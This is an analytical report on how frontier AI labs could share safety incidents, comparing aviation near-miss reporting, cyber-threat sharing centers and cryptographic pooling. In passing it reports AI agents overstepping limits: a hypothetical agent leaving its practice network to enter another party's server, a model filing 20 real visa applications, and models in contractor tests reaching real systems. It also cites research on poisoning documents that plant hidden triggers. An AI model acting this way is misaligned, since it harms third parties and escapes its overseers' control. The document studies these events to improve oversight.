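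The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* puts most of the blame on the position of the helicopter route, the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It lists "the absence of effective data sharing and analysis" among several contributing factors. The board recommended a public database of close encounters and a process for quickly notifying everyone involved in one.

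More sharing would have helped the Army and the airline, but the FAA already had the information it needed. An AI reporting system could fail the same way if labs received alerts and filed them without acting on them. The system would need a named person at each lab who had to answer every alert, and someone outside the lab who could see which alerts had gone unanswered. It would also have to reach developers that don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, because they are in much the same position as the Army's pilots were.

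### Does frontier AI resemble aviation?

| Condition | American aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | More than 220 operators in ASIAS | Six members of the Frontier Model Forum and a handful of others |
| Reports | 106,087 to ASRS in 2023 | Perhaps a few dozen publicly known events in 2026 |
| Shared equipment | Airlines fly the same aircraft types to the same airports | Each lab trains its own models, but labs share contractors and kinds of test |
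| Liability | On international flights, airlines owe compensation up to a set amount even if they weren't at fault | Mostly unsettled |
| Competition | Airlines generally avoid claiming to be safer than each other | Some developers use safety as a selling point |
| Regulator | The FAA licenses pilots and can ground an airline | No American agency licenses frontier developers |

The regulator probably matters most to voluntary reporting in aviation, since the FAA can offer pilots immunity only because it can punish them. No one can make Lab A a similar offer. A state could promise not to use a near-miss report against the lab, but the owner of the server that Lab A's agent entered could still sue.

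ASRS also protects individuals whose licenses are at risk, but AI engineers have no license to lose. Their main worry is their employer, which may have required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. An AI version would need to stop labs from punishing staff who report, or accept reports only from companies. The second option would produce far fewer reports, and company lawyers would read them first.

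Airlines that fly the same type of aircraft have a common interest in fixing its faults, which labs share only in part. If one airline finds a fault in the Boeing 737, every other airline that flies the 737 has the same fault and can ask Boeing to fix it. In the incident case, Lab A's contractor plays a role like Boeing's. But each lab designs its own models and hopes they will outperform the others'.

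A crash may frighten passengers away from every airline, even though airlines aren't responsible for each other's crashes in the way that reactor owners share the cost of a nuclear accident. An airline also gives up little by revealing that a runway sign is confusing. AI labs would share the blame for an accident too, but some of their findings are worth much more to a rival than a report about a runway sign.

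Aviation also separates the companies, the regulator and the investigator. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them. In the Washington investigation, the separation allowed the NTSB to publicly blame the FAA. AI developers mostly investigate themselves. GovAI notes that even the EU's rules, under which OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, don't require an independent investigation.

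### Six names are hard to hide

Removing a name protects a pilot because so many other pilots could have written the report. Suppose American airlines make 750,000 flights in a month, and a stripped report reveals four things:

| What the report reveals | Flights that still fit |
|---|---|
| The month | 750,000 |
| The aircraft type, which a fifth of flights use | 150,000 |
| The airport, where one in 50 of those flights lands | 3,000 |
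| That it was dark, as it was for a quarter of them | 750 |

With two pilots on each flight, 1,500 people could have sent it.

Suppose one of six labs reports an incident, and the report mentions a contractor that four of the labs use. Lab B is one of the four and knows that it didn't send the report, so three candidates remain. If the report adds that the agent was attacking a practice network in the first week of July, and Lab B knows that only one of the three was running such tests that week, it can identify the lab that sent the report.

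Each detail that is true of half the remaining candidates halves the list. Picking out one flight from 750,000 takes about 20 such details, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, while picking out one lab from six takes only three, because 2³ is eight. Sometimes a single detail is enough. In the evaluation case, Lab A requires stronger safeguards at a score of 60. If it had published that number in its safety policy, a report that mentioned a threshold of 60 would identify Lab A.

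Rare events are easy to recognize in aviation too. The 85 closest encounters near Washington happened over 39 months, or about two a month, so a report that gave the airport and the month would match very few of them. Aviation reports are hard to trace because ordinary mistakes are so common, which does little to disguise the most serious events.

An AI intermediary could wait until three labs had reported the same problem before it sent an alert. With only six labs, that might take months, and the contractor's link is dangerous now. The intermediary could also leave out the story and send only the cause and the remedy. That would reveal less, but readers would no longer learn how a sensible person came to make the mistake, which is part of what makes ASRS useful. NASA's analysts try to keep those details when they remove the names. Even combined figures can identify a lab when only a few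 labs contribute.

In the incident case, Lab A should therefore plan on being recognized and not count on anonymity to protect it in court.

### Proposals for an AI version

The most developed proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published in August 2026. It would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses, notify affected organizations, look for common causes and publish advice. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a model. Contributors at Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, and more than 120 organizations back the effort, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). None of the five named companies belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

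According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. They would have to warn customers of a credible data exposure within 72 hours. These deadlines are reasonable for learning from an incident but slow for a link that another lab may use the same evening.

Accascina likes the idea but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since its participating organizations would run it and governments could only observe. He wants reports to stay confidential and lessons to become public by default, so that developers outside the exchange can learn from them. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that pilots file reports because they get immunity, which SAFE can't offer. This may be a bigger problem. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see a near miss on their screens, while outsiders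 usually learn of an AI incident only if the developer tells them. Accascina answered that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

A government host could solve part of this. Croxton and colleagues modeled their proposed federal hub partly on ASRS. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar idea in which companies could voluntarily report near misses. But a federal office would need a law or a formal promise from regulators to offer anything like the FAA's immunity.

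Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that in September OpenAI began introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally. This resembles the airline programs, but ASAP reports also go to the FAA, so an airline can't quietly ignore them. No reporting system for AI yet appears to have a neutral body to hold the reports, protection for the people who file them and a way to share them with competitors.

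Outsiders have started to rate such arrangements. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) include whether official reporting explicitly covers near misses and whether authorities have published records of how they handled specific incidents. These criteria are useful, but the FAA had many near-miss reports, so raters should also check how many reports led to a change.

### The two cases

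The incident case fits aviation's model well. Suppose Lab A's engineer files a report that evening. An analyst phones to ask whether the contractor's other networks might have the same link. The analyst then removes the names of Lab A and the server's owner and alerts the contractor and every lab. Each lab can check the warning by inspecting its own connections. The system would need an analyst on duty at night, because ASRS's five working days would be much too long.

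A waiver modeled on the FAA's might not protect Lab A, because the FAA's excludes crimes, and deliberately getting into someone else's computer without permission is a crime in the United States. Lab A didn't intend its agent to do that, so it probably committed no offense, but its lawyers will want more certainty. An AI version should state that a report about an agent's unplanned actions qualifies, as long as the lab stopped the agent and told the server's owner.

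Aviation's reporting system is a poor fit for AI evaluation findings. An ASRS analyst can remove the pilot's identity and keep the important facts, but the most important fact in Lab A's report is its secret elicitation method. NASA can also publish its reports safely because a story about a confusing chart is harmless, while a report of a dangerous capability may not be. An analyst who phones Lab A can't confirm the result without seeing the records or repeating the test.

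A reporting system could still accept one part of the finding, that the old biology test was falsely reassuring. Labs could report failures of their tests without giving scores or methods, much as pilots report a faulty instrument. If three labs reported that adding tools had overturned an earlier pass, Lab B would have good reason to test again, though it would have to work out which tools to add.

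## Do cyber-threat sharing centers offer a working model?

Since 1999, banks have warned each other about hackers through a membership organization called an information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC. Frontier developers could share information about attackers and jailbreaks in the same way, and Lab A could warn other labs about the contractor. This approach is poorly suited to the biology finding, because Lab A would be describing its own product rather than a criminal, as a bank does. Sharing centers also have a weaker record than the number of warnings they send might suggest.

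### One address, from a bank to its competitors

In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged the industries that run essential services to set up sharing centers. Financial firms founded theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It is a member-owned nonprofit whose members pay fees based on their size and operate in more than 70 countries. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, so a bank can warn its competitors without reporting itself to its supervisor.

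Members mostly exchange indicators, which are technical traces of an attack, such as the internet address of the attacker's server or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. Suppose a clerk at a bank opens a fake invoice, and the file starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The warning then travels roughly like this:

1. The bank's security staff record the address and the file's fingerprint, and remove anything that identifies the clerk or a customer.
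2. They submit both through the center's secure website. They can leave out the bank's name, and they add a label that limits who else may see the report.
3. An analyst at the center checks the address. Hundreds of innocent websites may share it, in which case blocking it would do more harm than good. The analyst also looks for similar reports from other members.
4. The center writes the indicator in STIX, a standard format that security software can read. The entry contains the address, the date somebody first saw it, an expiry date and the analyst's level of confidence.
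5. Members' computers download new entries through TAXII, a standard method for moving STIX data between organizations.
6. A competing bank's firewall blocks the address. Its staff also search their old records and find a computer that contacted the same address last Friday. They report this sighting to the center, which makes the warning more credible.

Once the analyst approves the entry, software can finish most of the work in minutes. The competing bank learns that somebody in its industry received a fake invoice, but learns nothing about the first bank's loans, prices or plans.

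The label in step 2 comes from the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need to know |
| Amber | Those people, and the organization's clients if they need to know |
| Green | The wider community, such as other banks, but not the public |
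| Clear | Anyone |

The Traffic Light Protocol is a convention without legal force, and it covers who may see information but not how they may use it. If Lab A labeled its elicitation method Amber+Strict, Lab B would decide which of its staff needed to see it. A red label would limit the method to named people, who couldn't pass it to the engineer who has to run the test.

### Many indicators, few contributors

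The US government offers a similar free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which passes threat indicators between federal agencies, companies and sharing centers. The Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2016, and its agency CISA now runs it. In June 2018, the news site Nextgov reported that about 190 companies and other outside organizations were receiving indicators through AIS, but only six were sending any.

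That is about 3%. Rivalry can't explain such a low figure, because sharing a malicious address reveals hardly any secrets. Many companies have no staff who could spot a new attack, and those that do may not want to do the extra work or consult their lawyers. A few good contributors can still protect everyone when all the members face the same criminals. Frontier AI labs couldn't rely on a few contributors, because each lab is often the only one that knows what its unreleased model can do.

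The department's inspector general has repeatedly examined AIS. Its 2022 report, *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015*, cites CISA's claim that the number of indicators grew by more than 162% in 2019 and 2020, a figure CISA couldn't validate. Participants complained that most indicators came with too little context to act on.

According to the inspector general's *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2024), the number of indicators shared then fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and the number of participants dropped to its lowest level since 2017. The main cause was that one important federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving data from its own system into AIS. CISA also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. An AI center with six members would be even more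 exposed if one member decided to stop sharing.

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of competing security companies, scores what its members submit and requires a minimum from each. Its members resemble AI labs more than banks do, because information about threats is part of what they sell. *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* (Brown, 2026) reports that one member, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week and receives other members' indicators and unpublished research in return. A quota would suit AI labs less well, because a lab won't have a dangerous capability to report every week, and a minimum number of warnings would encourage it to send trivial ones.

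### Do the warnings prevent attacks?

A warning has to be fast to stop an attack. Verizon's *2015 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that three-quarters of the attacks it studied spread from the first victim to the second within a day, and more than 40% within an hour. If an analyst takes an hour to approve an indicator, the warning will often be too late for the second victim, though it may still help later ones.

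For *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence: Does It Really Help?* (2024), Jin and colleagues collected about 6 million STIX entries from ten public sources. They compared the dates with those on VirusTotal, a website where people check suspicious files and links. About 72% of the malicious web addresses appeared in the shared data on the same day as on VirusTotal or earlier, but fingerprints of malicious files arrived much later. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule for detecting the attack, and 19% of the entries about attackers contained errors.

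A bad indicator can cause a false alarm. In December 2016 the US government published a list of internet addresses that it linked to Russian hackers. An electric utility in Vermont checked its computers against the list and found a match on a laptop. A newspaper then reported that Russians had penetrated the American power grid. But the laptop wasn't connected to the grid, and an employee checking Yahoo email had apparently triggered the match.

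*Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) offers more encouraging evidence. It studied a group of more than 4,000 volunteers who shared reports of malicious websites during the COVID-19 pandemic. Most of the group's blocklist came from existing sources, and at most 3.6% of it related to COVID-19. But the volunteers added the most when they shared threats specific to the pandemic. Existing detection systems had flagged only about a quarter of the COVID-related sites by the time the group listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list.

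Even this shows only that the warnings were new. To measure prevented harm, researchers would need to compare similar organizations with and without the warnings, or at least count how often a warning led a recipient to block a real attack. When hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, FS-ISAC's members traded the attackers' addresses and defenses against them. This probably helped the banks attacked later, but the attacks continued for months, and nobody knows how much worse they would have been without the sharing.

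### The slow arrival of an AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security. Existing centers mostly serve a single industry, and this would be the first for a technology, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The center's main purpose would be to share information about AI-related security threats with banks, hospitals, power companies and other essential services, and the plan said less about labs warning each other.

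In February 2026, the government's AI information-sharing center was still only a draft memo. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said he knew of no timeline and that officials were still weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry. He wanted to get the design right so that companies wouldn't feel they had to create "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed roughly that kind of group, its SAFE exchange. The government center still doesn't appear to have opened.

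In the meantime companies have a guide. CISA (2025) published a playbook on how to share information about AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities voluntarily, which sets out the available protections and what the agency does with a report. About 150 specialists helped shape it in two practice exercises, which Microsoft and Scale AI hosted, according to CISA. The playbook deals with the security of AI systems, so it would help Lab A describe a break-in but not a biology score. CISA also has fewer people to answer reports. It had lost about a third of its staff in a year by the summer of 2026, according to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*

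The government has since created several other bodies, each with a different job.

ANCHOR-CI is a set of councils in which companies and agencies discuss threats to critical infrastructure. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CISA announced it in July 2026. CISA had wanted the framework to allow working groups on single topics, so AI developers could perhaps have one. But ANCHOR-CI lacks liability protection, and CISA can't supply it alone, because only a law can block private lawsuits, so a lab's lawyer might let staff attend but tell them to say very little.

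Gold Eagle is the clearinghouse for AI-discovered software flaws that the White House also launched in July. It checks reports, removes duplicates and sends the flaws to software makers through the same platform that CERT/CC uses. Companies should still report active incidents elsewhere, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had oversold the program but could see it helping organizations decide what to fix first. At the launch, the White House had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with existing sharing centers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

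*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House AI task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of the task force's leaders, Emil Michael, is the defense official designing the process for labs to report incidents. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, which runs the government's main sharing programs, had no visible role when President Trump announced the task force.

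The task force has sent labs mixed signals about reporting problems openly. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in November members discussed how to let banks, energy companies and emergency services report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences. They also discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, but had not adopted any. EconoTimes adds that Congress has again extended the 2015 Act's protections for sharing cyber-threat information, this time until December 11, 2026.

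These channels carry information mainly from companies to the government. Hoefer explains that the federal guidance of October 2026 creates another such channel for reporting near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA.

MITRE, the nonprofit that holds the airlines' pooled data, has run a scheme for sharing AI incidents among companies since October 2024. Organizations can send it descriptions of attacks on AI systems and of failures in them. It removes identifying details and shares the reports with participants. The founding partners included FS-ISAC, JPMorgan Chase, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Most of them use or defend AI systems rather than train frontier models, so the scheme is better suited to warning a bank about problems with its chatbot than to warning one lab about what another found in a biology test.

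### What researchers want from a center

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of information and incidents ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The participants wanted dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among labs, other companies and the government. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, whose test environments let four labs' models reach real systems in 2026. The paper discloses that several of its recommendations could bring Irregular business.

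Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, want an AI-ISAC with a narrower purpose. Frontier developers and national security agencies would use it to exchange intelligence about people who secretly tamper with models. An attacker could, for example, plant documents online in the hope that a lab will train on them. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of various sizes a hidden trigger for bad behavior.

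A list of those 250 documents would be an almost ideal indicator. Another lab's software could immediately search its training data for them, and the list would reveal little about the sender except that the sender had come across them.

Both agendas are mostly about attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. In neither of Lab A's cases is there an attacker.

### Whose secret is it?

An indicator describes an attacker outside the company that shares it, and it loses its value quickly because attackers change their addresses. A competing bank that learns an address this week gains some protection but no lasting advantage. But Lab A's elicitation method gets more out of a model, and it may still be useful to Lab B a year later.

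An incident caused by a lab's own model also fits awkwardly into a system designed for outside attackers. In one case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August, according to Hoefer. The State Department could have reported where the applications came from, but that information would have led to Anthropic's test rather than to a criminal. Other labs needed to know what had made the model leave the practice form, and a blocklist would not have included that information.

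The Frontier Model Forum's three categories therefore suit an ISAC to very different degrees.

| Category | What a lab could send | What it reveals about the sender | Fit with an ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | Addresses and behavior patterns of accounts that copy or attack models | That somebody targeted it | Good |
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreak prompts, or a list of poisoned documents | A weakness in its safeguards, or a few of its data sources | Good if other models share the weakness, otherwise limited |
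| Capabilities of concern | A test method and what it brought out | How strong its model is and how to improve one | Poor |

Threat reports still need careful handling, because a suspicious account may belong to an innocent customer, and a mistaken warning could lead several companies to block that person. The center should send evidence and let each company decide how to respond.

Jailbreaks suit this kind of sharing because another lab can try the prompt on its own model in minutes and report whether it succeeded. The response to a capability finding is much harder to automate. Labs could write the finding in a machine-readable format, but a firewall can't act on a finding such as a biology test being too easy. Someone has to repeat the test, interpret the result and perhaps delay a product.

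### The two cases

In the incident case, an ISAC could send other labs a specific address to search for, which is more useful than a general warning. Lab A reports the contractor's name and the address of the gateway its agent used to leave the practice network. The center removes Lab A's name, labels the alert Amber+Strict and sends it that evening. The center should also tell the contractor, which can close the link. Lab B's software then searches old test records for traffic through the same gateway. Anthropic needed about a day to find its first incidents, and a known address could make such a search much quicker.

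Lab A should not include the address of the server that its agent entered. Unlike the address in a bank's warning, which belongs to the criminal, this one belongs to the victim, whose server still has a weak password. Sending it to every member would spread information that somebody could use to break in.

A center could also connect incidents that companies announce separately, as Irregular's four customers did. If one of them had reported the fault to a shared center in July, developers outside that group could have checked their own tests weeks earlier.

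The center's main advantage in this case is speed, but limited legal protection is its main weakness. The 2015 Act may lapse on December 11, and even if it stayed in force, it wouldn't protect Lab A from the server's owner.

In the evaluation case, an ISAC adds little to the mechanisms already available. Its analysts specialize in malicious software, so they would need outside biology experts to confirm the jump from 38 to 64. A useful alert would also have to mention the search tool and the self-checking. Members who had agreed to forward attackers' addresses might reasonably refuse to forward details that improve a competitor's model.

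Sightings are the one part of the ISAC procedure that could help here. Each lab could repeat its own test and privately tell the center whether an earlier pass had turned into a failure. The center would then tell its members only how many labs had reported this change. With so few labs, members might still guess which ones had failed, and Lab B would have to trust that the others had run the test properly and answered honestly.

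## Can labs compare findings without revealing them?

Rival labs can use cryptography to count their incidents, or to find the ones they have in common, without showing each other anything else. Lab B could learn that its competitors have run into a problem it should look for. But it couldn't learn how Lab A raised its biology score unless Lab A revealed the method. These techniques protect six labs less well than a hundred employers, because a total from fewer contributors reveals more about each one.

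| Method | A question that it can answer for labs |
|---|---|
| Secure multi-party computation | How many incidents have all the labs had in total? |
| Private set intersection | Which kinds of failure have both labs seen? |
| Cryptographic commitment | Did Lab A really have this finding in March? |
| Information escrow | Has anybody else reported the same thing? |

### Adding up secret numbers

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs. Suppose Labs A, B and C have had 3, 0 and 2 incidents in which an agent left its test environment, and they want to know only the total. They agree to do arithmetic modulo 101, a prime number larger than any total they expect. That means they count from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0.

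Each lab splits its count into three shares that add up to the count, ignoring multiples of 101. Lab A, whose count is 3, picks 47 and 88 at random. Its last share then has to be 70, because 47 + 88 + 70 = 205, which is 3 more than twice 101. Lab A keeps 47 and sends 88 to Lab B and 70 to Lab C. The other labs do the same with their own counts.

| | Share for Lab A | Share for Lab B | Share for Lab C | Sum modulo 101 |
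|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A's count | 47 | 88 | 70 | 3 |
| Lab B's count | 15 | 62 | 24 | 0 |
| Lab C's count | 90 | 33 | 81 | 2 |
| Subtotal that each lab announces | 51 | 82 | 74 | 5 |

Each lab adds up the shares in its own column and announces the subtotal. The three subtotals add up to 207, which is 5 more than twice 101, so the labs have had five incidents in total.

Lab B has seen only one of Lab A's shares, the 88. If Lab A's count is 3, its other two shares must add up to 16. If the count is 0, they must add up to 13. Exactly 101 pairs of shares fit each possible count, so Lab B can't infer anything about the count from the 88. *N-Parties Private Structure and Parameter Learning for Sum-Product Networks* (2025), which applies the technique to companies that can't pool their data because of competition or privacy law, describes the same guarantee. Labs B and C could work out Lab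 A's count by combining what they know, but they could do that anyway by subtracting their own counts from the total.

The same method can count labs instead of incidents. Each lab enters 1 if it has seen a certain problem and 0 if it hasn't.

### Finding matches between two lists

Private set intersection lets two labs find out which entries appear on both their lists while keeping the other entries hidden. The labs must first agree on a code for each kind of failure, such as 12 for an open internet link, 35 for a monitor that reacted too late and 58 for a reused password. If Lab A has seen 12 and 35, and Lab B has seen 12 and 58, both labs learn that they share 12, while 35 and 58 stay hidden.

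A common version is based on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a 1976 technique that lets two strangers agree on a secret even if others can read their messages. Each lab chooses a secret exponent, 3 for Lab A and 7 for Lab B, and both again work modulo 101.

1. Lab A raises its codes to the power of 3. For example, 12³ is 1,728, which leaves 11 after division by 101. The 35 becomes 51. Lab A sends Lab B 11 and 51.
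2. Lab B raises those numbers to the power of 7 and returns the results, 29 and 15, in the same order. It also raises its own codes to the power of 7 and sends 38 and 71.
3. Lab A raises 38 and 71 to the power of 3, which gives 29 and 68, and returns them in the same order.
4. Both labs see that 29 appears in both sets of results. Lab A knows that its 29 started as 12, and so does Lab B. Both have seen an open link.

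The match appears because the order of the powers makes no difference, so both labs end up with 12²¹. Lab A can't tell that the 68 started as a reused password, because it doesn't know Lab B's power. With numbers this small, Lab A could try every power until one fitted. Real systems first convert the codes into numbers hundreds of digits long, or use an equivalent kind of arithmetic, so that ordinary computers would never finish the search.

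A dishonest lab can still learn the other lab's complete list by entering every code in the vocabulary, because every code the other lab entered will then match. The labs could limit how many codes each may enter, but a limit low enough to prevent this might also exclude a lab with many real failures.

### Sealing a finding with a date

Lab A may want to prove later that it had a finding on a certain date, without revealing the finding yet. It can do this with a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the string or find a different text that produces it. Lab A publishes the string, which cryptographers call a commitment, now and the text later, and anybody can check that they match.

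A plain hash is unsafe if the text is easy to guess. Suppose labs use a standard sentence, such as "Our model solved 64 of 100 biology tasks." Lab B can hash that sentence with every score from 0 to 100 and see which version matches, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second.

Lab A can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the sentence before hashing it. Four random digits would raise the number of guesses to about a million, which a computer could still make easily. With 40 digits, a computer making a billion guesses a second would need far longer than the age of the universe. When Lab A opens the commitment, it reveals the random number along with the sentence.

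In the evaluation case, a commitment could make Lab A's warning a little more credible. If Lab A had published its commitment before anyone outside Lab B knew the launch date, Lab B could at least be sure that Lab A hadn't invented the finding to delay the launch.

A cryptographic commitment proves only that Lab A had recorded a finding by a certain date, and the finding could still be false. Lab A could also publish dozens of commitments to different scores and reveal whichever one suited it. A numbered public register would discourage this, because everyone could see how many commitments Lab A had never revealed. Lab A's lawyers may also dislike creating a dated record of the danger.

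### Waiting for a second report

In 2012 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed "information escrows" for people who are afraid to speak up first. An employee could deposit a sealed complaint about a manager, and the escrow agent would forward it only if someone else complained about the same manager. Callisto, a platform for survivors of sexual violence, uses a multi-party computation protocol based on work at Boston University, according to *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024).

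Labs could use an escrow when each fears being the only one to admit a mistake. Lab A would deposit its report about the contractor, and nobody would read it until another lab filed a matching one.

The labs can lock their reports with a key that takes two matching reports to recover, so they don't have to trust the agent to leave the reports sealed. Suppose software turns the contractor's name and the failure code into a straight line, y = 5x + 7. The key is 7, the value of y where x is 0. Lab A encrypts its report with the key and deposits one point on the line, (3, 22). In arithmetic modulo 101, exactly one line passes through that point for every possible key, so nobody can tell from the point alone which key is right. When Lab C has the same problem, its software produces the same line, and it encrypts its report with the same key and deposits another point, (8, 47). The slope between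 the two points is 25/5 = 5. Subtracting 3 × 5 from 22 gives the key, 7, which opens both reports.

The line has to be derived partly from a secret that a separate server holds. Otherwise the agent could try the name of every known contractor until one opened a report.

An escrow's weakness is that a report stays sealed until another lab reports the same fault. Suppose three other labs use the contractor, and each has an independent 25% chance of noticing and reporting the fault this month. The chance that none of them does is 0.75³, or about 42%. In that case, Lab A's report would stay sealed while the link stayed open.

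### Pay in Boston and hacking losses at MIT

Boston employers have used multi-party computation for about a decade to measure the pay gap between men and women. Many had promised to give their pay data to the Boston Women's Workforce Council but worried about lawsuits and publicity. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that at first no third party would hold the raw figures. Boston University then offered a way to add them up without anyone collecting them.

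*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev et al., 2016) describes the protocol. Suppose two employers have payrolls of 90 and 60.

1. Each employer's web browser adds a random number to its payroll. The first adds 512 and sends the university 602. The other adds 333 and sends 393.
2. Each browser encrypts its random number so that only the Council can read it.
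3. The university adds the disguised payrolls and gets 995.
4. The Council decrypts the random numbers, adds them and gets 845. It subtracts this from 995 and learns that the payrolls total 150.

The university never sees the random numbers, and the Council promises not to look at the individual disguised payrolls. If the two worked together, they could recover every employer's figures. The real system also does not compute a total until at least five employers have contributed.

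Participation grew from 69 employers in 2016 to 114 in 2017 and 134 in 2021, according to the Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial Wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers*. The employers' own records showed a wider gap than federal surveys had. The council's *2023 Annual Report* found that women earned 21 cents less than men for each dollar of base pay, compared with 30 cents less in 2021. The 2023 data covered 165,475 employees. Massachusetts has since chosen the same technology for a statewide system, under a law that requires employers with at least 100 staff to submit wage data, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*.

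The organizers had more trouble with people than with the mathematics. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the project took two years from first idea to first use, partly because the university had to win over nervous employers. A collection session usually lasts two weeks, and the Council has to settle every question before the session starts. Some employers still insisted on non-disclosure agreements covering disguised numbers that meant nothing on their own. Lapets and colleagues thought a "non-collusion agreement" with penalties would protect employers better. AI labs would probably want both kinds of agreement.

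Mistakes were another problem, because the organizers couldn't look at the entries to check them. In 2018 nine companies used a version of the system for one week to total their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's entry exceeded the software's limit of about 4.3 billion and caused an error. The team recovered from this error, but Lapets and colleagues warn that undoing a wrong entry is often impossible.

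Researchers at MIT have built something closer to what AI labs would need, a platform called SCRAM on which companies pool data about cyberattacks. The companies encrypt their figures, the platform adds them up while they are still encrypted, and every company must then use its own key to help unlock the total. The economist Andrew Lo, who helped develop SCRAM, had earlier co-written *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (2011), which suggested that financial firms compute their joint risks without revealing trade secrets.

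In the first run, in 2020, six or seven very large companies contributed data on 50 security incidents. MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* gives the number as seven, while *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, gives it as six. Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. One was a failure to block unauthorized ports, the openings through which computers communicate, although every company had said that it blocked them. Combined totals might similarly show AI labs that there are failures in test networks everyone believes are sealed.

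The platform's first version was clumsy. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that staff had to type the data into computers cut off from the internet, that the platform could only count and add, and that one company entered its data in the wrong format.

In a later run, 25 companies in one industry reported only four incidents between January 2021 and June 2023, with total losses of $580,000. More than half of the losses traced back to companies failing to evaluate their employees' security skills. The participants had expected much larger losses. Several suspected that companies willing to join such a study were unusually careful, and Reynolds and colleagues consider that likely.

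### How much does a small total give away?

Multi-party computation hides everything except what people can infer from the answer, and they can infer a lot when there are few participants. In the example with three labs, Lab A subtracts its own 3 incidents from the total of 5 and learns that Labs B and C had 2 between them. If the total had been 3, Lab A would have known that neither of them had any. Repeating the calculation can reveal more. If Lab D joins next month and the total rises from 5 to 9, the others can guess that Lab D had 4 incidents.

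The SCRAM results show the same problem with real losses. The platform revealed that three companies had lost $580,000 in total. Two had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and the third had lost between $5,000 and $50,000. If one of the first two had lost $400,000, it could subtract that from the total, allow for the third company's loss, and conclude that the other had lost between $130,000 and $175,000. Reynolds and colleagues used subtraction to estimate the largest loss at about $450,000.

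AI labs would also have to worry about what is already public. Google announced its incident in Irregular's tests weeks after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced theirs. Suppose the Frontier Model Forum's six members had secretly counted in the meantime how many of them were affected, and that Amazon and Microsoft were not. A count of four would have shown that one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an unannounced incident. Amazon, knowing it had none, could have narrowed this down to Google or Microsoft.

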